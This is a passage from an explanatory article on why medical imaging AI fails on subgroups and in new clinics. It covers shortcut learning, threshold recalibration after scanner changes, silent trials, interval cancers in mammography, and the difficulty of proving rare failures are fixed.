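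A gap between groups can also come from a shortcut or a missed subtype. Bissoto and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that gaps between men and women on chest X-rays often come from tubes and other devices that are more common in one sex. In the mammography study, race had no significant link with missed abnormalities once the researchers adjusted for the other factors. If a device is causing the gap, retraining on more images of the affected group would be the wrong fix.

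### What became of the shortcuts

The COVID-19 systems probably did little direct harm. DeGrave judged it "safe to assume" that they were rarely or never used clinically, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Doctors had laboratory tests for the virus and seldom needed an X-ray to diagnose it.

Some later systems handle chest drains well. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for ordinary collapsed lungs was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. A network trained to report drains as a separate finding should be less likely to confuse them with the disease.

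That explanation fits another of their results. The largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who weren't upright, the only subgroup in the study that the 124 findings didn't cover. But collapsed lungs are also harder to see when a patient is lying down, so the drop is weak evidence about labels. The manufacturer funded the study and employed most of the researchers, the test images came from the same population as the training images, and the study included only 65 ordinary collapsed lungs without a drain. The study is still good evidence that the 2020 gap came from particular data and labels, and that developers can avoid it.

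Another remedy is to show the network where the disease is. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, had people trace the edge of the collapsed lung on the training images. Their final system had an AUC of 0.892 for patients with a tube and 0.831 for those without. An earlier version, with tracings on only about half of its positive images, had AUCs of 0.767 and 0.601. Among collapsed lungs with a gap wider than one centimetre, the tube no longer made a significant difference to the final system's performance. The improvement can't be credited to the tracing alone, because the final system was also trained on images from more hospitals.

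The question remains open for newer types of model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, examined MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and medical text. They measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2020. The comparison is only approximate, because they used software to label the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. When they checked five images by eye, three labelled "no drain" did have one. They also report that, in an earlier study, six related models all did better on images with drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses drains as a test case, with training sets arranged so that 75% of the images of collapsed lungs show one.

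Subtle findings are still harder to detect than obvious ones, even for commercial products. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (July 2026) reports the best results for conspicuous findings, such as collapsed lungs and fractures, and lower sensitivity for faint or diffuse ones.

### Searching for failures that nobody has labelled

The most direct method is to complete the label scheme. Experts list every subtype that matters, label the test images accordingly, and score each subtype separately. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that developers routinely report results this way, by grade, stage, tumour type and scanner. This finds failures only in the subtypes that experts thought to list, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. It is also expensive, although AI is making it cheaper.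 In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a detector for chest drains that needed only 30 minutes of training on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set, with 97.1% accuracy overall, and the researchers used it to label other collections, accepting that some of those labels would be wrong.

Reviewers who audit a model's errors, as Oakden-Rayner did with the chest drains and hip fractures, don't have to guess the subtype beforehand, but they must be able to see the pattern in those errors.

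Clustering, a common form of slice discovery, uses a program to search for groups of images on which a network often fails. Before the network produces its score, it turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. It tends to process images with similar lists in similar ways. The program groups test images with similar lists, and researchers check whether any group has an unusually high error rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on images of collapsed lungs without giving the program labels for drains. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, a difference that a person looking at the two groups would have had a good chance of spotting. On the limb X-rays, the method failed to separate out images with either degenerative disease or metal implants.

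Two papers from October 2026 extend this idea. Bissoto and colleagues used a program to sort their heart X-rays into 15 groups, based on the network's scores and representations from a general-purpose image model. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, race and type of X-ray view. Across the program's groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 10% to 98%.

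Part of that spread comes from the method. If a program groups together images that the network scored highly, sensitivity in that group will be near 100% and specificity near zero, however good the network is. The most extreme group fits this pattern, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The grouping is still useful because it shows that about four in ten of the network's positive results in that group were wrong.

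Other groups had more recognisable features. One contained many heavy men, and the network found only about 10% of their enlarged hearts. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. After the researchers retrained the network to do better on that group, its accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers (averaged over those with and without an enlarged heart) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The test used only 200 images, so the gain could be chance. The records could not explain some of the groups. Two others, linked in the records only to tubes and other support devices, differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

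Clustering can also miss rare failures. The smallest of the 15 groups held 223 images. A type of heart that appears in one X-ray in 1,000 would contribute only about 22 images to the whole test set, so failures on it could be hidden in a larger group's average, just as they are in the overall average.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), who work with the X-ray AI company AZmed, analyse the texture of images rather than what they show. They use a Fourier transform to break each image into patterns ranging from broad shading to fine grain, and record how strong each scale of pattern is. These measurements reflect properties such as sharpness, noise and processing, which are rarely noted in patients' records and which a network's internal representation may suppress. The researchers then group images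 with similar profiles and pool those that fit no group.

For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, the network's AUC was 0.835 overall. It stayed between 0.824 and 0.863 when patients were grouped by age, sex or X-ray view, which would have looked reassuring, but it was 0.645 in the worst group when images were grouped by texture. Chance does not explain the general pattern, because AUC varied more across texture groups than across random groups of the same size and mix, sometimes nearly twice as much.

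The method flags images on which the network may do badly, but it doesn't explain why. Neither the look of the images nor the patients' characteristics readily explained the poor performance. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, the network did not do clearly worse on the unusual ones than on the rest, so the method may miss failures unrelated to unfamiliar images.

Both methods could help a hospital decide which images a doctor should read. Once the groups exist, a program can assign a new patient to one without knowing the diagnosis, and Bissoto and colleagues propose sending patients in the weak groups to a specialist. But the choice of group matters. Halimi and colleagues compared the unusual images with the full test set nine times, across three findings and three outside collections. The network did worse on the unusual images in seven comparisons and better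 in two. In those two, if a hospital had sent only the unusual images to a doctor, no doctor would have checked the images that the software handled less well.

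## Why does a well-tested system go wrong in a new clinic?

A network's weights are fixed after training, so it doesn't adapt when the images it receives change. A new clinic may have different scanners, different patients or its own way of processing images, and all of these may change at an existing clinic within a few years. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a system was tested on and the patients it is used on. Distribution shift can make a system worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Often, though, the system still ranks patients as well as before and goes wrong only because the threshold for calling a patient sick no longer fits the scores.

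### Same ranking, different results

Imagine a system that scores ten patients, four of whom have the disease, and reports any score above 0.50 as positive. At one new clinic, the scanner makes every score 0.20 higher. At another, it makes every score 0.20 lower. Bold marks the positive results:

| Patient | Original clinic | High-scoring clinic | Low-scoring clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
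| Healthy | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Healthy | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Healthy | 0.33 | **0.53** | 0.13 |
| Healthy | 0.38 | **0.58** | 0.18 |
| Diseased | 0.47 | **0.67** | 0.27 |
| Healthy | **0.56** | **0.76** | 0.36 |
| Diseased | **0.62** | **0.82** | 0.42 |
| Diseased | **0.71** | **0.91** | **0.51** |
| Diseased | **0.78** | **0.98** | **0.58** |
| Sensitivity | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| False alarms | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
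| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The AUC is the same in all three clinics because it measures only ranking. In each clinic, the diseased patient scores higher in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Yet the system flags seven people instead of four in the high-scoring clinic and misses half of the diseased patients in the low-scoring one. A threshold of 0.70 in the high-scoring clinic, or 0.30 in the low-scoring one, would restore the original result exactly.

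A clinic where the system's scores are too high would probably notice quickly, because healthy people would fill its follow-up appointments. A clinic where the scores are too low would see fewer recalls and no false alarms, which would look like an improvement until the missed patients came back ill.

In practice, scores don't all shift by the same amount, but a new threshold can still correct the problem if the scores stay in the same order.

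### The hip-fracture system at Stanford

The Adelaide hip-fracture system, which outscored five radiologists on local X-rays, had this problem in California. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested it on 81 hips from Stanford, 40 of them fractured. The AUC was 0.980, against 0.994 in Adelaide, a difference that could be due to chance. But at the preset threshold of 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The system missed ten of the 40 fractures and raised no false alarms. Chance is a poor explanation for this drop, even with so few patients, because the 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 40 runs from about 59% to 87%, well below the Adelaide figure. The researchers judged that the system would be "clinically unusable" there at that threshold.

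Getting sensitivity back above 95% required lowering the threshold to 0.0001. Sensitivity was then 97.4% and specificity 87.8%, with five false alarms among the 41 healthy hips. A score of 0.0001 clearly didn't mean a one-in-10,000 chance of a fracture. The scores ranked the hips in roughly the right order, but a given score indicated a different chance of fracture at Stanford.

The new threshold is uncertain. The team chose it using the same 81 images, after seeing the answers, and with only 40 fractures it depends on the scores of two or three hips. Stanford would have needed to check it on more X-rays before using it on patients.

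### Google's mammography system in the NHS

In a larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated one system first on past mammograms and then in working clinics. The past mammograms came from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. The researchers counted any cancer that appeared within 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen.

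The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities are low because more than half of the 2,001 cancers were found only after the screen being assessed. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening found at the time and about a quarter of those found later. Among the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88% and the exact lesion in 58%.

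The researchers counted the specificity as non-inferior using a margin of five percentage points, but the 0.9-point drop still means roughly 1,000 extra false alarms among the 114,000 women without cancer.

The AI did best on first screens, where a reader has no earlier mammogram for comparison. It recalled 7.1% of these women, against 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. On later screens it recalled more women than the readers did. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, the human-AI pair caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two had caught.

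The team then ran the system at two of the five services, covering 12 sites in London, between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI processed mammograms from 9,266 women, typically within 20 minutes of screening, but the readers never saw its results. The researchers had set each service's threshold using images from around 2016, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's.

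After about two weeks, they found that it was far higher and raised the thresholds:

| | AI, original threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The live AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old images when the team scored both in the same way, so it did not reveal the problem. The live figure is based on 73 cancers diagnosed within three months, so it provides little information about cancers that the readers missed. The new threshold brought Service 1 to the edge of the target, but Service 2 was still 5.3 points above its first readers.

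Several things had changed since 2016, including the scanners. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. This difference was easy to miss in the average because only 4,692 women had been imaged on the newer model, compared with 77,840 on the older one. The readers were also recalling fewer healthy women than before, especially at Service 2, which accounted for part of the gap between them and the AI. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to compensate for moderate drift, but think large changes in imaging may require retraining.

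### Too few cancers to notice

The London team caught the problem in two weeks because it made the AI recall too many women. A fall in sensitivity would have been much harder to notice, because a service can measure the AI's recall rate almost immediately but learns about many missed cancers only over the next three years.

Even the cancers found straight away are too few to help much. Service 1 recorded 23 during the whole live phase, or two to three a week. If the AI's sensitivity for such cancers dropped from 90% to 80%, the expected number of misses among 23 would rise from about two to about five. But an AI with 90% sensitivity would still miss five or more about one time in 14, so five misses would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

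The recall rate is quicker to measure, but it can change for harmless reasons. The AI's and the readers' figures both varied markedly from week to week as different groups of women came in. In the older data, first readers recalled 11.8% of first-time attenders but 5.5% of women overall, so a week with many first-time attenders can change the comparison even if the software hasn't changed.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within about five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. Service 1 would need more than a year to detect that many among all women, and far longer among any minority group.

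The researchers' early warning also depended on human readers, because the team compared the AI's recall rate with that of a person reading the same mammograms. Without that reader, the team could have compared the AI only with its own past results, and would have had more trouble telling whether the software's behaviour or the patients had changed.

### A threshold for every scanner

A single threshold can fail even within one screening programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of scanner. The system gives each mammogram a score of up to 100. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 37 on the Siemens scanner, 30 on the GE and 16 on the Philips.

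With a threshold of 23 for all three scanners, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips scanner, but only two of 62 on the Siemens. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 reduced the misses to eight, which is still a lot. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few Philips images, and suggest that programmes may have to stop using an AI system on some scanners. The evidence that the AI does worse on the Philips scanner isn't strong, since it comes from a few dozen cancers, most of which the radiologists had found themselves.

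Mixing scanners can also lower the overall AUC. If one hospital had both of the scanners from the ten-patient example and calculated a single AUC for all 20 patients, it would get 0.81 instead of 0.96. Some healthy patients from the high-scoring scanner would score higher than diseased patients from the low-scoring one, even though the ranking within each scanner's patients was as good as before.

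Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. All three did better on Philips images than on GE ones, so the Swiss result doesn't mean that Philips images are bad for AI in general. But the thresholds didn't transfer between manufacturers here either. When the researchers set a threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, the false positive rate rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. When they applied a threshold set on Philips images to GE images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers.

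A hospital can cause a shift by updating the software on its existing scanners. In a British programme described by Ciurescu and colleagues, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's threshold, and local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. An update to the mammography machines' software also roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, so each software version needed its own threshold.

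### Eye screening in Thailand

Sometimes the software can't give an answer. Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of these images were clear enough to assess, but a clinic can't leave out patients whose photographs are blurred.

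Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They visited regularly over eight months, in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Poor lighting produced photographs that the system couldn't grade, which frustrated its users, as NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports. Slow internet connections delayed screening, and some patients had to come back another day. There was also concern about the time, travel and expense this could mean for patients.

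Accuracy on gradable images doesn't count the images the software rejects. If software rejects one image in five and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer to only 76 patients in 100. Another 20 get no answer, and someone has to photograph them again or refer them.

The field study describes an early deployment, and the system's accuracy was better in a later one in Thailand. When researchers tested it on patients there, its accuracy compared well with that of specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the results. The commentary treats the effects on care as still unsettled, including whether an immediate result makes patients more likely to attend a referral and whether the system frees staff for other work. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found evidence from live use and from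 tests in four countries, but no published evidence on how the system performed after it went on the market.

### What local calibration takes

Local calibration means choosing the threshold again using the clinic's own images, without changing the network. Someone runs the software on past images from patients whose outcomes the clinic knows, and works out the sensitivity and recall rate at each possible threshold. Clinicians then have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to find one more cancer, and managers have to say how many extra appointments the clinic can staff.

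Taking the cancer cases and the healthy patients from different periods can distort the threshold. This can happen because cancers are rare, so whoever gathers the images may draw the cancer cases from the years with the best records. Schurz and colleagues simulated the problem with healthy women from early years and women with cancer from later ones. The resulting threshold increased the false positive rate by 87% to 130% in a representative population, mainly because the scanners and their software had changed in between.

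Small omissions from the calibration set matter too. When the researchers left out women with the densest breasts, the AUC hardly changed, but the resulting threshold raised the false positive rate by 27% to 35%. A statistician or someone with similar training therefore needs to check that the calibration set matches the clinic's patients and equipment. Someone also needs to report every scanner change so that the calibration can be redone.

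Hospitals may not recalibrate a system even when they know they should. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a commercial system called Mia in live screening in Aberdeen, the programme with the 48.3% recall rate. The manufacturer recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, but time constraints and governance rules prevented it, so the team reused thresholds from older images. They also stopped all changes to the scanners' hardware and software during the study. That was sensible for seven months, but a screening programme can't stop updating its equipment indefinitely.

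### Silent trials

A silent trial, such as the London phase of the Google study, runs the software on current patients but hides the results from the people treating them. It tests every step from scanner to score under ordinary conditions, and a bad result harms nobody.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from its original collection. In a silent trial at the researchers' hospital in Toronto, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney.

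The team first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. Then they noticed that the original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some unprocessed. When they processed the new images and saved them as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, it was 0.91 in a second silent trial, although specificity was still only 54%. A new threshold would not have fixed the original failure, because the model no longer ranked patients with the blockage above those without it.

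Live use also exposes faults outside the AI itself. In Aberdeen, images from 4,992 women, 29% of the total, never reached the AI because old hospital software ended the mammographers' sessions after 30 minutes without activity.

All this takes more staff than calibration does. In Toronto, the clinical team treated the infants as usual while a separate research team ran the model on each new scan and later recorded who had surgery. In London, engineers had to connect the AI to the screening database and the image archive, ethics committees had to approve the study, and women had to be able to opt out, which 43 did. The national screening software had no way to record the AI's results automatically. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still used paper worksheets, which software can't follow, to tell readers which mammograms to read next.

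Someone also has to study the cases where the AI and the readers reach different decisions. In South Birmingham, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran Mia silently alongside ordinary double reading for eight months, then reviewed those cases (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*).

A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the software's results. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it also can't directly show that the software saves pathologists work or reporting time. Like other comparisons with the readers' original decisions, a silent trial can make the AI look worse than it is. The Aberdeen team avoided this by having people look again at the mammograms of 1,345 women whom only the AI had flagged, which led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses.

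Hospitals have little guidance on running silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found that these trials have received less attention than either building models or testing them formally in the clinic. An international group called Project CANAIRI is drafting guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, told mivision that she would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adjust or retire these tools once they are in routine use.

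## Do the failures go away as the systems improve?

Some do. One direct way to find out is to run two versions of the same software on the same images. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, did this with Transpara, a commercial mammography system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. They used 117,709 screening examinations from central Norway. The older version was 1.7, which Swedish radiologists used in a large trial called MASAI. The newer one, 2.1, has a redesigned network and, according to the manufacturer, learned from images from more hospitals and makes of scanner. The table gives the share of examinations that received the top score of 10:

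| Examinations | Number | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 117,709 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 737 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Recalls where no cancer was found | 3,071 | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version was better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but no better at flagging interval cancers, which were diagnosed after a negative screen. It also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. So it agrees more closely with the decisions to recall women made by the radiologists who first read these mammograms, including the mistaken ones.

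With only 200 interval cancers, the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. Between the two versions, 23 of these cancers rose to the top score and 24 dropped from it. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share given the top score runs from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about six.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that AI reading mammograms alone may be approaching a plateau. Counting both kinds of cancer, the newer version had an AUC of 0.928. Two other commercial systems had reached 0.928 and 0.921 on Norwegian screening data, and a system trained in Norway had reached 0.925. Such similar scores are some evidence of a plateau, but the four systems may share a weakness that a different approach would fix.

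The researchers estimate that AI could pick up at most 33.0% to 44.5% of interval cancers. The lower figure is the share that got a 10 from both versions, and the upper figure is the share that got a 10 from version 2.1. The upper limit could be higher, because 113 of the 200 cancers (56.5%) got a 10 from at least one version. But some of those scores must be due to chance, since about one examination in ten gets a 10 anyway.

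### Cancers that leave no trace on the image

A better network can extract more from an image, but it can't recover information the image doesn't contain. Suppose 1,000 mammograms are alike in every feature that could matter, and two of the women have cancer. Any system has to treat all 1,000 the same way. It can recall everyone, which means 998 false alarms, or no one, which means two missed cancers. Statisticians call this irreducible error, and it also applies to a radiologist looking at the same mammograms.

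To estimate how many interval cancers are of this kind, radiologists go back to the earlier mammograms and look for signs. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 cancers from Bergen. Tomosynthesis builds up thin slices of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. Three radiologists knew where each cancer had later appeared, but didn't see the AI's marks. The researchers then checked whether Transpara 2.1 had marked the right place:

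| What the radiologists saw at the site | Cancers | Right place marked by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An obvious sign | 8 | 5 |
| A subtle sign that might justify a recall | 10 | 5 |
| Something non-specific | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing that would justify a recall | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 16 |

The AI located 35% of the cancers, but only one of the 19 (41% of the total) where the radiologists saw nothing. Seventeen of those 19 were found more than a year after the screen, which fits the researchers' view that most were fast-growing tumours that weren't yet visible. The AI also failed to mark three of the eight obvious cancers correctly. A better model could catch those three, because their signs were already visible.

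In another 11 cases, the AI gave a raised score but marked the wrong part of the breast. Counting by score alone would have credited it with 27 cancers instead of 16. Larsen and colleagues didn't check where the marks were, so the AI probably spotted fewer than 45% of the interval cancers in their study.

Other systems also miss most interval cancers. One located nearly a third of them on tomosynthesis, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*. Google's system flagged 25.0% in the NHS study by Kelly and colleagues.

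A Swiss review by Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, used a stricter method. The researchers mixed the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers with 90 normal ones and didn't tell the three reviewers where the cancers were. The reviewers agreed that 37 of the 119 (31.1%) needed further tests, and the researchers classed these as potentially missed. A commercial system, ProFound AI, gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 19 of the 37 (51.4%) and 11 of the other 82 (13.4%).

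Subelack and colleagues take the high scores among the 82 cancers as a sign that AI can detect some cancers that radiologists can't see, but the scores could be ordinary false alarms. The software gave high scores to these cancers no more often than to women without cancer, for whom the paper cites a rate of 13.4%.

The judgment that nothing was visible is partly a matter of opinion, though. In 42 of the 82 cases, at least one of the three reviewers had suspected something before the group decided against further tests. Moshina and colleagues also cite an earlier study of ordinary mammograms, in which an older version of Transpara correctly marked 37 cancers that radiologists had classed as invisible. Some failures that look unavoidable today may therefore be preventable.

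In the United States, *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) sorted 148 interval cancers by cause. Radiologists had made a reading error in 17% of cases, 24% were occult (hidden on the mammogram), and 5% were due to technical faults in the imaging. The AI flagged 90% of the reading errors with a score of 8 or more. That is a lenient threshold, because an older version of Transpara gave such scores to 32% of all the Norwegian examinations. The AI was also better at locating visible cancers than invisible ones, so it does best on the cancers that a careful radiologist could have found.

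### Information the software never receives

Some misses depend on facts that aren't in the image. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,427 women screened at Johns Hopkins, where radiologists could see results from the AI tool Transpara. Eighteen women had a cancer diagnosed within a year of a negative screen. MRI scans of high-risk women found nine of these cancers, eight appeared as lumps that could be felt, and a chest CT scan revealed one by chance. Transpara had marked only three of the 18 in the right place. Retraining it on more mammograms might help it find a few more, but it would still have no information about a lump that a woman had felt. A doctor who knows about the lump can order an ultrasound even if the mammogram looks normal.

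Missing information can also cause false alarms. Among women without cancer, Transpara put about 6% of those with earlier breast surgery or a metal biopsy marker in its highest risk category, compared with 2.7% of the others. Surgical scars can look like cancer, and a radiologist who knows about the operation has a reason to discount them. Developers could fix some of these errors by redesigning the software to use earlier mammograms and medical records.

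A mammogram with no visible cancer can still help show who needs another kind of test. RSNA describes a study of Mirai, a network that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from features such as breast density. The researchers applied it to mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. The 20% of women with the highest scores included 42.4% of the 524 who later had interval cancers, about twice what chance would produce. A screening programme could use such scores to decide whom to offer an MRI, although Mirai hadn't found the cancers themselves.

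Further tests don't always find the cancer, either. In the Swiss review, 15 of the 37 women with potentially missed cancers had further tests after the original screen, and these found nothing. A higher AI score might not have helped these women.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Software can also appear to fail because the reference standard is wrong, for example when a cancer that nobody has diagnosed yet is counted as a healthy result. If 1% of the answers in a test are wrong, a system that is always right will score 99%. A system that learned the same mistakes from its training labels could score higher.

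Better labels reduce this problem, but getting them can mean leaving hard images out of the test. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to recognise findings on chest X-rays. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, while radiologists labelled the test images directly. For one test set, three radiologists reviewed each image, and the organisers kept only the images on which at least two agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes disputed images, which are probably among the hardest.

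### Failures that better models have reduced

The best evidence for optimism comes from hip fractures. The Adelaide system was slightly worse than radiologists at finding subtle fractures. But AuntMinnie reports that OccuNet, the newer system from Wenzhou, found 94.7% of 189 fractures whose first X-ray had shown no definite break. Radiologists found 86.2% and emergency doctors 68.8%. The software therefore missed about ten fractures, and the average radiologist missed about 26.

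OccuNet found nearly all of these fractures and correctly cleared 98.8% of the patients without a fracture across its test groups, so the X-rays must have contained useful signs after all. Its developers trained it on only 810 patients and added simulated blur, overexposure and shadows to X-rays to prepare it for poor images. All the patients had a CT or MRI scan as well as an X-ray, so they may not represent everyone who arrives with a sore hip. The developers want trials in working hospitals next.

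*Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity* supports the same conclusion. The study compared software with radiologists' reports on 197 fractures in which the bone had not moved out of place. The software classified 189 as positive, two as negative and the rest as doubtful. The radiologists classified 160 as positive, 15 as negative and the rest as doubtful. A rule that combined the software and the reports still missed two fractures, as many as the software alone. The study took place at a single centre, and half of its X-rays showed a fracture, so the software may do less well elsewhere.

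### Do broader models help with rare findings?

Developers also hope to reduce rare failures with foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge collections of images. These networks can then be adapted to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026) trained RayDINO on 840,000 unlabelled chest X-rays. They argue that a network trained on labels tends to keep only the information it needs to predict them. Learning from the images alone should preserve more, including features that matter for rare findings that have few labels.

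The table shows average precision from two separate tests. Average precision is high when the images with a finding come near the top of the model's ranking, and a perfect score is 1.0. Random guessing scores roughly the share of images that have the finding, so it scores lower on rare findings. Comparing two models on the same findings is therefore safer than comparing one model's results on common and rare findings. "Common" means present in more than 10% of images, and "rare" means present in less than 1%.

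| Test | Model | Common findings | Rare findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moutakanni and colleagues | RayDINO | 0.570 | 0.227 |
| Moutakanni and colleagues | Best rival in each group | 0.561 | 0.161 |
| Dong and colleagues | Winning entry | 0.734 | 0.468 |
| Dong and colleagues | Entry built on Ark+ | 0.690 | 0.359 |

RayDINO barely beat its rivals on common findings but had a clear lead on rare ones. It also did much better at recognising misplaced tubes and catheters, which are uncommon but dangerous, with an average precision of 0.486 against 0.171 for the next best model. Even so, 0.227 is far from reliable detection.

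The competition gives less reason for confidence in foundation models. Ark+ was trained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays, but the entry built on it came fourth and trailed the winner by more on rare findings than on common ones. The winning team instead adjusted its training so that rare findings appeared more often and counted for more. This shows that broad training doesn't guarantee good results on rare findings, but the entries differed in too many other ways to show that foundation models are a poor choice.

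For the rarest findings, the competition's scores mean little. On hydropneumothorax, where both air and fluid surround the lung, they ranged from 1.000 to 0.003. The test had 1,400 images, so a finding present in fewer than one in 1,000 would appear about once. With a single positive image, the score, average precision, is 1 divided by that image's rank. A score of 1.000 means the image ranked first, and 0.003 means it ranked around 330th.

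The competition also tested the models on six findings for which they had no training labels. The best entry scored 0.878 on scoliosis (a curved spine) but only 0.023 on infarction (tissue death from lack of blood).

Results have been more encouraging for sarcomas, rare cancers of bone and soft tissue. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared several foundation models with an older network when only a few training slides were available. All the foundation models did better than the older network, and one, TITAN, performed well with a single training slide per diagnosis. The foundation models worked best when the training and test slides came from the same scanner.

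These tests cover labelled conditions, so they don't show whether hidden stratification has been overcome, where a model performs poorly on a subtype but the results for the broader label hide it. Even for labelled findings, *Uncertainty‐suppressed long‐tailed learning with lightweight feature adaptation for multi‐label chest X‐ray classification*, from October 2026, concludes that recognising rare ones "remains an open problem".

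### How many cases would prove that a rare failure has gone?

A new model may fix a rare failure without anyone being able to prove it. Suppose the software misses 1% of fractures of a certain type. The chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Testers therefore need at least 299 such fractures, with no misses, to say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

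The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* cases without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*. If only one fracture in 1,000 is of the type in question, testers have to go through about 1,000 fractures to find each case:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no misses | Fractures to collect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
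| 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3 million |

At the Royal Adelaide Hospital's rate of roughly 500 hip fractures a year, collecting 300,000 would take about 600 years.

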